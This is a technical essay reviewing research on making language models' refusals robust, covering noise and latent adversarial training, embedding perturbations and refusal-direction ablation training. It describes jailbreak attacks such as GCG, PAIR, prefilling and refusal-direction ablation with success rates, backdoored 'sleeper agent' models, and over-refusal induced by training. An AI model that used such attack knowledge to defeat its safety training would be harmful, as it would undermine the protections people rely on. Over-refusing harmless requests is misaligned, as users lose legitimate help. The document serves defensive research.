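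LAPT also trains only on harmful requests and safe replies, with no harmless requests to balance them, so one would expect some over-refusal. Mathematics problems and everyday-knowledge questions would not reveal it, and Gu and colleagues did not test for it.

### The missing comparison

LAPT gives the model extra training on safe replies and adds noise during that training. The extra training alone might make refusals more resistant to noise. For example, if it raised the probability of each word of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.99, it would take more noise to make the model comply, even if the model had never trained with noise.

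Separating the two effects requires a model trained on the same replies for the same number of steps, but without the noise. Gu and colleagues trained such models and used them to show that LAPT adds little training time or memory use. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training took 54 seconds without noise and 57 seconds with it, and memory use was almost the same. They don't report success rates for the models trained without noise.

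Other studies suggest that noise can have a benefit beyond that of extra training. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, fine-tuned several copies of Gemma 2B on GSM8K, varying the number of passes through the data and the number of distinct examples. Under strong activation noise, all the copies had similar accuracy, so extra training alone did not make them more resistant to noise. However, this was a mathematics task, and refusal may behave differently.

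Safety training gives more direct evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from practising refusals. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a run that trained on refusals without any perturbation. It reached the lowest training loss of the paper's runs but stayed clearly more vulnerable. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared safety training with and without noise, and found that noise helped in layers where safety was sensitive to it and made results worse in the others. If practising refusals were the only cause, the location of the noise shouldn't matter.

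These results make it plausible that the noise in LAPT contributes to its effect. They can't show how much it contributes, because Chen and colleagues optimised their perturbations, while LAPT draws them at random.

### Testing with the same kind of noise

LAPT's main test uses noise from the same distribution as the noise used in training. That is a reasonable first check, but a model can resist one kind of random noise and not another. Shahani and Scheutz added Gaussian noise to all layers at once and adjusted its strength separately for each model. Harmful replies became more common in most of the models they tested. They found no strength that had this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the model went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. But the single-layer probe often broke the same model's refusals, so someone who had tested it only with all-layer noise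 would have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

Which layers are weakest also depends on the disturbance. Zhang and colleagues studied approximations that developers use to make models run faster, such as storing activations at lower precision. These approximations introduce small errors into the activations even without an attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the approximations raised the attack success rate from 0.19% to as much as 69.23%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Errors in the first few layers did the most harm, and errors in later layers did hardly any. Gu and colleagues found that the effect of random noise on the same model peaked at layer 17. A repair focused on the layers where one probe succeeded could easily miss the layers that matter for another disturbance.

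Gu and colleagues had two other tests available, their own gradient-based perturbations and the prompt optimiser GCG, but they do not report results from either on the LAPT models. They also did not ablate the refusal direction, which would be especially informative. Random noise removes little of any one direction, so a model could learn to withstand it by producing a stronger refusal component, whereas ablation would remove that component however strong it was.

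Training on random noise may also be inefficient. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared it with training on optimised perturbations of the same size in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. The optimised perturbations usually gave a better balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness, although the results for text generation were mixed. They also found that some training runs, including some with random noise, strengthened hidden behaviours they had planted in the model earlier. Training with noise can therefore make a failure worse if the training data contain no examples of it.

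*Vaccine* (2024), a study of models that must stay safe through later fine-tuning, illustrates how training with perturbations can reduce accuracy. Across the random-noise settings tested, the harmfulness score fell from 56.4 to 16.6, but accuracy on the new task also fell, from 93.8% to 46.6%. Gradient-based perturbations lowered the score only to 44.2 but kept accuracy at 89.0%. No random setting beat a gradient-based one on both measures. LAPT may face a similar trade-off, given how much of the weight change Gu and colleagues had to discard.

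### The peak that moves

The two versions of the paper present nearly the same LAPT results very differently. In 2025, Gu and colleagues listed the dataset and LAPT among their four main contributions and described the method as a precise intervention at fragile layers. They concluded that it made models more robust without compromising general performance. The conference version moves LAPT to a paragraph in the discussion and an appendix, and omits the AdvBench and HEx-PHI results. In its limitations section, Gu and colleagues warn that LAPT may lead to "whack-a-mole", in which fragility reappears at new layers after each repair.

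The warning is based on the change in peak layer, which the 2025 version reported in a table but did not discuss. The peak moved in all six models, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Gu and colleagues infer that a model's most vulnerable layer shifts after robustness training.

The first half of that inference is better supported than the second. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the peak appeared to move to layer 19 after LAPT, but another of their analyses had already put it there before training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the peak before training was tied with layers on both sides at 0.35, so its exact position meant little. Training also shrank the differences between layers, which makes it easier for chance to determine which layer is highest. The longest move, from layer 27 to layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, is harder to dismiss, but showing that training caused it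 would require repeated measurements with different seeds before and after training.

Even if the peak really did move, "whack-a-mole" is a pessimistic description of these results, because the new peak was lower than the old one in every model, and much lower in most. The description would fit if a different kind of perturbation restored the old success rates, but Gu and colleagues did not test that.

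They also conclude, more optimistically, that training aimed at particular layers makes the whole model more robust. The experiment can't really support this either. ASABench contains failures from every layer where the probe succeeded, so LAPT was probably training many layers from the start, and noise added at an early layer also reaches the later ones. A better test would train on failures from only a few late layers and then perturb the earlier ones.

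## How does training against the worst perturbation work?

Random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction, so at each step latent adversarial training uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging perturbation of a limited size. It then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely despite that perturbation.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever a score is positive, and computes the score from an activation with only two numbers:

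$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Suppose a harmful request has a score of $s = 1.2$, so the model refuses. Let $w = (0.3, 0.4)$, and allow perturbations of length 3. Pushing the first coordinate down by 3 lowers the score by 0.9 to 0.3, so the model still refuses. The most damaging push points directly against $w$. Since $w$ has length 0.5, this push lowers the score by $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ to $-0.3$, so the model complies.

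Suppose a developer knows only about the push against the first coordinate and trains the model to withstand it. One solution is $w = (0, 0.5)$, with $b$ adjusted so that the request still scores 1.2. The known push now has no effect, so the model fully passes the developer's test. But $w$ still has length 0.5, so a push against the second coordinate still lowers the score to $-0.3$.

For any $w$, the lowest score within a distance $\epsilon$ of the activation is

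$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; w \cdot (h + \delta) + b \;=\; s - \epsilon \|w\|$$

Training against the worst perturbation therefore has to raise $s$ or shorten $w$. Raising $b$ would raise $s$, but the model would then also refuse more harmless requests. Shortening $w$ makes the scores of harmful and harmless requests more alike. If the activation of some harmless request lies within $\epsilon$ of the harmful request's activation, no choice of $w$ and $b$ can make the model refuse the perturbed harmful request and still answer the harmless one, because the perturbation can make the two activations identical. Training would then have to change the earlier layers to move the two activations further apart.

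### The search and the update

In a real model the later layers are not linear, so nobody can write down the worst push and an optimiser has to look for it. Let $f$ be the layers up to the perturbed one and $g$ the layers after it. Casper and colleagues give the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for a training prompt, $y_i$ for the reply the model should give and $L$ for the loss on that reply.

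The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent. The optimiser computes how the loss responds to each entry of $\delta$, takes a small step that increases the loss, and shortens $\delta$ if it has become longer than $\epsilon$. After several such steps, it holds $\delta$ fixed and uses an ordinary training update to change the weights and reduce the loss. Then it starts a new search. In the example, once the first repair had moved the weakness to the second coordinate, the next search would find the push against that coordinate. LAPT updates the weights in the same way but does not search for the worst perturbation.

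A few gradient steps find a bad perturbation, which may not be the worst one. A low loss at the end of training therefore shows that the model withstands this search, but a stronger search might still succeed.

### From described inputs to activations

The idea goes back to 2019, when Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger were considering models that behave well during training but badly on some rare input afterwards. Ordinary adversarial training searches for bad inputs and trains on them, so it doesn't help with inputs that the search can't produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factored. A developer could not write down those factors, but somebody might publish them one day.

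Christiano's suggestion was to relax the adversary's task, so that it only has to describe a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably. Hubinger turned this into a penalty, which in simplified form is

$$P\big(\alpha(x)\big) \times P\big(\text{unacceptable behaviour on } x \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is an input that the model meets in use and $\alpha$ is the adversary's description of it. The first factor makes a situation count for little if it is unlikely to arise.

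Latent adversarial training replaces the description with an activation, which might represent "the factors are present" even if nobody knows the factors. But the method also replaces the first factor with only a limit, $\epsilon$, which restricts how far an activation may move without accounting for whether any input would move it there. This makes the search practical, but I expect it to cause most of the method's problems.

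Casper and colleagues, who credit these 2019 proposals, perturb activations only to prepare a model for inputs that nobody has foreseen. They do not assume an attacker who can edit activations. To test the method, they planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in several models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data while perturbing one layer. In language models, an early layer worked best, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat.

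Casper and colleagues found that latent perturbations had a much larger advantage over input perturbations for images than for text. They scored each type by the trade-off it gave between ordinary accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks. On an image classifier, latent perturbations improved this score by 68% more than input perturbations did. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was 1.1%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, latent perturbations removed the same backdoors better than input perturbations with one training dataset and worse with another. The study did not test jailbreak prompts.

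### Giving the adversary a target

The adversary in that study was untargeted, meaning that it pushed the model away from the desired reply without aiming at any other. A model can move away from a refusal by rambling, which does no harm and teaches little. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a destination. Each of their training examples pairs a harmful request $x$ with a safe reply $c$ and a harmful reply $r$. The adversary chooses $\delta$ to minimise

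$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

and the weight update minimises the same expression with the two replies exchanged:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

A model could achieve a low defence loss by refusing everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues add another term to the training loss, computed on harmless requests without any perturbation. This term rewards good answers for Llama-2 and penalises departures from the original model's predictions for Llama-3. The penalty generally worked better.

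The perturbations apply to the prompt's tokens but not the reply's. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. They settled on four layers spread through the network, using 8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments and 4, 12, 20 and 28 for backdoors. Each layer has its own limit on the Euclidean length of $\delta$. They chose the limits by trying a range of values, and there is no obvious better way, since the length of an activation vector has no clear meaning.

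On Llama-3-8B, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It did much worse against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. However, it reduced general performance less.

### Perturbing only the embeddings

An adversary can also perturb the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, before the first layer. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) proposed two such methods, CAT and CAPO. CAT resembles the targeted method above, except that its penalty on the harmful reply is $\log P(r \mid x, \delta)$. This term falls without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, so CAT needs a cut-off to stop training from lowering it indefinitely. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the bounded form, $-\log(1 - P(r \mid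 x, \delta))$, but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues did get such a model with the bounded form, which suggests that these losses are sensitive to the rest of the set-up.

CAPO compares the perturbed model with the original model $P_0$ on the unperturbed prompt:

$$m = \log \frac{P(c \mid x, \delta)}{P_0(c \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(r \mid x, \delta)}{P_0(r \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

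The loss is lowest when the safe reply has gained a fixed margin, $1/(2\beta)$, over the harmful one, and it rises again beyond that margin. Because this limits how far training pushes the two replies apart, CAPO does not need a separate set of harmless requests.

The limit $\epsilon$ was between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model. The random probe of Gu and colleagues added noise as long as the activation itself, but a perturbation found by search can have a large effect even when it is small.

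The main attraction of perturbing embeddings was that it takes less compute. R2D2, an earlier method, trains on text that GCG has optimised. Optimising each text takes about 2,570 passes through the model, compared with 20 for an embedding perturbation. Over the whole of training, R2D2 needed 299 times as many passes as CAPO.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the comparison that is missing for LAPT. They trained the model Gemma with CAPO but without the perturbations, and it became no more robust, so the perturbations were responsible for CAPO's robustness gain in Gemma. In their strongest result, a Phi-3-mini model resisted every attempt by three kinds of jailbreak prompt. However, the test used only 40 requests, so the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

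They also report that a model's loss under embedding perturbations predicts its loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four data points, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Why would this help against text?

Robustness to small changes in embeddings may not carry over to text. If two token embeddings have the same length and are nearly perpendicular, replacing one with the other moves the embedding by about 140% of its length, far beyond a perturbation limit of 5% or 10%. Training on small embedding changes therefore covers very few actual changes of wording, so any protection it gives against jailbreak prompts must come from generalisation.

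Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical account. They study a simplified transformer that learns to solve regression problems from $N$ examples in its prompt. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$, and the later attack alters $M$ of the examples themselves by up to $\rho$. They prove that the error $R$ under attack satisfies

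$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers the bound, so training on embeddings does help against changes to the input.

The formula for the trained model shows that, with a fixed embedding matrix, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows, whatever examples it receives. A model that ignores its prompt is hard to attack, but it is also of little use. The equivalent in a chat model would be refusing everything, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the most robust of their Gemma models had no usefulness left. So the theorem establishes a link between the two kinds of robustness in a simple case, but it doesn't show that a language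 model can be both robust and useful.

Fu and Wang also used the bound to derive a method that extends CAT with a penalty on the spread of the singular values. Across six models, this method sometimes produced more robustness than CAT and sometimes less. The comparison is weak evidence for or against the theory, because the two methods also weighted the safety loss differently, and changing the strength of the new penalty by a factor of five had no consistent effect.

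### Results from 2024: jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent and embedding perturbations in their jailbreak experiments. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, AutoPrompt is another method that optimises text, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

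| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, where it seems to have made the model more vulnerable. Adding the perturbations removed at least half of the attack success that remained. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.6 percentage points.

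The rates in the table depend heavily on the judge. With a different automated judge, the original model's rate was 54.0% for PAIR and 59.6% for GCG, although the ranking of the training methods was much the same.

The table also doesn't show what the latent perturbations contributed, because the last column includes embedding perturbations. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding perturbations separately and found that they reduced the success rates of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding latent perturbations gave the best average result, but there was little room for improvement.

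The backdoor experiments are a better test of the original idea, because the training never used the trigger. The five models came from a competition and gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained the trigger, a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues used preference optimisation to train them to prefer harmless replies, with and without a latent adversary that pushed towards harmful ones. A separate model scored the replies for safety. In one case, the score with the keyword present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after training without the adversary, and to 2.7 after training with it.

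In the least successful case, the score rose from −4.6 to −4.3 and then to 0.0, while the same model scored 3.9 without the keyword. The adversary greatly weakened this backdoor but did not remove it. Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest that their method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour survives safety training. Their adversary wasn't given the keyword, but it was given the kind of behaviour to look for, which a developer facing a real sleeper agent might not know.

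They also applied the method to unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Here the adversary perturbs activations to make the unwanted text more likely, and training makes it less likely. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the model Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% before unlearning. One standard method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding the latent adversary reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But up to 20 further training steps on two examples raised the score to 63.0% with the standard method alone and 55.4% with the adversary added. Most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights, and the adversary only made it somewhat harder to recover.

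### Attacks that nobody has written

A prompt affects the later layers only through its activations. If those layers refuse for every activation within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$, they therefore also refuse for every prompt whose activations fall inside that ball, including prompts no one has thought of yet. Casper and colleagues add that a model's internal representations are more compressed and abstract than its inputs, so one perturbation may represent many prompts. The finding that six very different kinds of jailbreak prompt all suppress the refusal direction fits this well.

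However, the argument provides a guarantee in very few cases. It assumes that the search has found the worst perturbation in the ball. It also assumes that the prompts being compared have equal length, but a jailbreak prompt usually has more tokens than the plain request. Finally, a jailbreak prompt also changes the activations of the reply's tokens, because these draw on the prompt in the early layers, but the method of Sheshadri and colleagues perturbs only the activations of the prompt's tokens.

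Even without these complications, the ball doesn't match the set of changes that prompts can produce. In the example with $w = (0.3, 0.4)$, suppose that rewording a request can lower the first coordinate by up to 5 but the second by no more than 1. Lowering the first by 5 reduces the score from 1.2 to $-0.3$, so a prompt can break the refusal with a change that lies outside the ball of radius 3. Meanwhile, the worst push inside the ball is $(-1.8, -2.4)$, which no prompt can produce because it lowers the second coordinate by more than 1.

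This also changes how we should judge the developer's repair. With $w = (0, 0.5)$, a prompt can lower the score by at most 0.5, to 0.7, so the repair works against the prompts in this example even though it achieved nothing by the worst-case measure. A larger ball would include all the reachable states but also many more unreachable ones, and a model that learns to refuse in all of them may lose some of its ability to answer harmless requests.

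Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some latent states correspond to no real input. They see this as part of the method's appeal, because a search that isn't limited to known inputs may find failures that a developer would miss. They clip each perturbed activation to the range of values in the current batch, which excludes the most extreme states. They also tried measuring distance relative to how much each entry normally varies, and found no clear difference.

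Sheshadri and colleagues call the norm ball "arguably unnatural" because activations vary more along some directions than others. In one of the unlearning experiments, they rescaled the space so that the ball followed this natural variation. Unlearning became weaker, but general performance fell less. They also changed how they updated the weights, so the rescaling may not be the cause.

Another approach is to add training examples outside the small balls around plain requests. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with actual jailbreak prompts, and reports that the mixture generalises better than earlier methods that used only one or the other. If so, embedding perturbations alone had left gaps that real prompts could fill. Adding these prompts takes more computation and makes the defence partly dependent again on attacks that people already know how to generate.

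## What happens when a model must learn to refuse without its refusal direction?

Latent adversarial training has to search for a new damaging perturbation for every batch. Ablating the refusal direction stops most refusals in an undefended model and requires no search, because researchers can compute the direction from a few averages. Three methods therefore use this ablation as the training perturbation. They train the model to refuse harmful requests with the direction removed, so that refusal has to depend on something else. ReFAT removes one direction and recomputes it as training proceeds. DeepRefusal removes a fixed direction at random places in the network. Fail-closed alignment removes a growing set of directions, up to ten. All three seem to make models much harder to break by ablation, although research groups have measured very different amounts of protection.

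### ReFAT and the worst perturbation

Yu and colleagues developed ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training. Every four training steps, it computes a refusal direction for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then ablates these directions with probability $p$ while the model trains on harmful requests:

$$L = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, \text{ablated})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

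The response $y$ is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. Yu and colleagues got the best balance with $p = 0.5$. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests both with and without the refusal direction, and to answer harmless ones with its activations intact. An update takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training.

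Yu and colleagues justify replacing the search by arguing that ablation approximates the worst perturbation. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length on harmful requests that a model had refused. They ranked the vectors by how far each shifted probability from a refusal to a compliant answer. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst of the hundred.

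This is a weak test, because random vectors are very poor attacks. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 entries, so a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, and the best of 99 random vectors reaches about 0.04. If the model responds roughly linearly, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to the most damaging direction would usually be a stronger attack than all 99. A fair test would compare the refusal direction with perturbations found by gradient search.

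The published formulas also don't match the claim. They add the refusal direction, which should make refusal more likely. They also define the safety score as one log-probability divided by another, so the score rises as refusal becomes less likely. Taken literally, the formulas imply that a vector with a high rank protects refusals. These are probably mistakes in the write-up rather than in the experiment, but the argument needs a cleaner demonstration.

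The case for ReFAT therefore depends on how the trained models performed. Yu and colleagues trained a control on the same data with $p = 0$, which is ordinary refusal training, and other models with CAT, which perturbs embeddings. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three judges.

| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
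| Llama3-8B, PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama3-8B, ablation | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, ablation | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 61.4 | 54.7 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-7B, PAIR | 38.4 | 29.5 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-7B, ablation | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

The control makes these results much easier to interpret than those of LAPT. Refusal training alone barely helped against GCG, so most of ReFAT's improvement on that attack must come from the ablation. ReFAT also reduced the success of PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in fluent language and was not used in training. ReFAT's largest advantage over CAT is against ablation, as expected, since it was trained on ablation.

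The ablation had little effect on plainly worded requests. On Llama3-8B, ReFAT reduced harmful replies from 10.4% to 7.6%, while refusal training reduced them to 4.9%, but the gap between the two methods could be due to chance. Scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, changed by less than one percentage point in all three models. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT over several values of $p$ and sets of layers but used the default settings for CAT, so the comparison may slightly favor ReFAT.

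When Yu and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in the trained Llama3-8B, its replies often started in the friendly tone of a compliant answer and then turned into a refusal. The ablation evidently still affects the opening of the reply, but the model recovers. Some GCG attacks still succeeded, and in several of these the model answered in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because they computed their refusal directions from prompts in uniform English. This is a guess based on a few examples, and computing the directions from more varied prompts could test it.

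### Why DeepRefusal fixes the direction in advance

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a single fixed refusal direction at every layer throughout training. Xie and colleagues compute many candidate directions on the original model and keep the one that best passes the two usual tests, causing refusal when added and preventing it when ablated. They also tried recomputing the direction during training, because the activations change as the weights change, but the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed these tests.

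The instability probably arises because the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts always differ, whether or not the model uses that difference to refuse. Once the model has started to refuse by other means, the difference may reflect little more than subject matter. Ablating it would then make refusing no harder. ReFAT uses each new direction without testing whether ablating it affects refusal.

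Xie and colleagues report a version of DeepRefusal that recomputes the refusal direction as ReFAT does. On Llama3-8B, ablating the trained model's refusal direction succeeded on 75.8% of harmful requests, compared with 0.2% for the version with a fixed direction. However, the two versions may differ in other ways. Prefilling attacks also succeeded 76.2% of the time against the recomputing version, even though DeepRefusal includes training against prefilling, which worked in the other versions that kept it.

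Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. The published description can be implemented in more than one way. Yu and colleagues describe the operation as removing the refusal direction, but their pseudocode subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless activations. This moves the average harmful activation to the average harmless one. Ablation removes an activation's component along the direction completely, whereas this subtraction leaves part of it behind when the component is larger than average. So far, the original results depend on a single group's experiments, though none of this shows that they are wrong.

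### Random ablation and harmful openings

DeepRefusal decides at random where to ablate. For layer $l$ and token $t$, the activation becomes

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat r \cdot h_{l,t})\,\hat r$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The ablation happens only when both are 1, so with $p = 0.5$ it affects a quarter of the positions on average. It erases what earlier layers have written along $\hat r$, but the next layer may be intact and can write the refusal signal again. The training therefore favours models that compute the signal repeatedly, in many layers and for many tokens.

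Repetition alone would not protect the model from an attack that ablates the refusal direction everywhere, so the model must also learn to refuse without it.

The second part of the method comes from Qi and colleagues (2025), who observed that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. In some training examples, the reply begins with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model then has to switch to a refusal. These examples get a weight of 0.2 in the loss.

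Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with each part separately and with both together. The training did not include CodeAttack, which presents harmful requests as programming tasks. The last two columns give separate results for ablating the original model's refusal direction and for ablating a direction recomputed on the trained model.

| Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | Original direction | New direction |
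|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Refusal training | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Harmful openings only | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Ablation only | 5.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each part protects almost perfectly against the attack it imitates and hardly at all against the other one. Against GCG, either part alone leaves a success rate of 50%, and the two together reduce it to 2%. GCG optimises text to make the model begin with a compliant phrase, so it may work both by suppressing the refusal direction and by getting the model past the start of its reply. A model that can resist only one of these effects would then defeat the attack only some of the time. The GCG test used 100 requests, but the difference is far too large to be chance, and Xie and colleagues found similar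 rates with three random seeds.

Ablation accounts for most of DeepRefusal's protection against CodeAttack on Llama3-8B, but on Mistral-7B DeepRefusal only reduced the attack's success rate from 86.5% to 73.5%. Harmful requests translated into French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi or Malayalam succeeded less than 6% of the time on the trained models, compared with up to 57% on the originals. This is some evidence that ablation training also protects models in languages other than English, although translation is a much milder test than an optimised attack.

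Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction risks moving refusal to a new direction. This happened to Llama3-8B with $p = 0.3$. Ablating the original direction succeeded on only 11.1% of requests, but ablating a newly computed one succeeded on 73.5%. A developer who tested only the original direction would have thought the training had largely worked. In this set of experiments, the success rate for ablating a newly computed direction fell to 3.3% with $p = 0.5$ and to zero with $p = 0.7$.

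Even at the recommended value, the problem remained in Llama2-7B, where the rate was 0.0% with the original direction and 36.9% with a new one. It isn't clear why heavier ablation of one fixed direction would stop refusal from coming to depend on another. Part of the explanation may be that the model becomes quicker to refuse. On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 20.0% with no ablation to 28.5% with $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% with $p = 1$. Xie and colleagues say that DeepRefusal doesn't significantly increase over-refusal, but they don't report the rate for the original models, so readers can compare DeepRefusal only with other defences.

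### Removing every earlier direction as well

If refusal moves to a new direction, a developer can find and remove that one too. But removing only the newest direction lets the model return to an older one. Coalson and Hong avoid this by removing all the directions found so far, a method they call fail-closed alignment. The name comes from safety engineering, where a system fails closed if a partial failure makes it deny access.

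Each round starts with a search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient-based procedure of Wollschläger and colleagues. The method adds this direction to its list, removes every direction on the list from the activations at every layer and token, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests in that state. The next round starts with the retrained model. After ten rounds, Coalson and Hong keep the version that performed best on a small set of other harmful requests.

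Removing several directions takes some care when they are not perpendicular. Suppose $h = (2, 1, 2)$, and the first two rounds have found $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $r_2 = (1, 1, 0)$. Removing $r_2$ alone gives

$$h' = (2, 1, 2) - \tfrac{3}{2}(1, 1, 0) = (0.5, -0.5, 2)$$

which still has a component of 0.5 along $r_1$. Removing $r_1$ first and $r_2$ second doesn't work either. The first step gives $(0, 1, 2)$ and the second gives $(-0.5, 0.5, 2)$, which brings back a component along $r_1$.

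The solution is to remove the span, which is the set of all weighted sums of the directions. Coalson and Hong compute perpendicular unit vectors that cover the same span, put them into the columns of a matrix $Q$, and replace each activation with

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Here the columns of $Q$ are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the result is $(0, 0, 2)$. It has no component along either direction or any combination of them, so the model can base its refusal only on the third coordinate.

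The training loss combines refusal under this projection with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, h')\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's predictions $\pi_\theta$ have moved from the original model's predictions $\pi_0$. The harmless requests include 200 that only sound harmful. Gemma2-2B answered 40.8% of the harmless requests when trained without the penalty and 94.5% with the penalty at its strongest setting, while the average success rate of four jailbreak methods rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

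Coalson and Hong generate both the refusals and the helpful answers with the original model. When they instead used ready-made replies from another source on Gemma2-2B, the attack success rate nearly doubled. They suggest that part of the training had gone into learning an unfamiliar style.

### Ablating all ten directions

Coalson and Hong tested Llama3-8B by cumulatively ablating the directions used in training, first $r_1$, then $r_1$ and $r_2$, and so on. With all ten removed, the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests rose from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a variant by removing only the newest direction in each round. The attack success rate against this variant rose steadily as they ablated more directions, reaching 97% with all ten removed.

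Both models had learned several directions that could cause refusal. In each model, five of the ten directions reduced compliance to below 80% when added to harmless prompts. The models differed in whether they could still refuse without these directions. In the variant, the directions all triggered the same mechanism, which failed when all of them were missing.

The variant went through the same number of training rounds as the full method, so it also controls for the amount of training. On Gemma2-2B, it was about five times as vulnerable to jailbreak prompts as the full method, so the joint removal added robustness beyond what repeated refusal training with single ablations provided.

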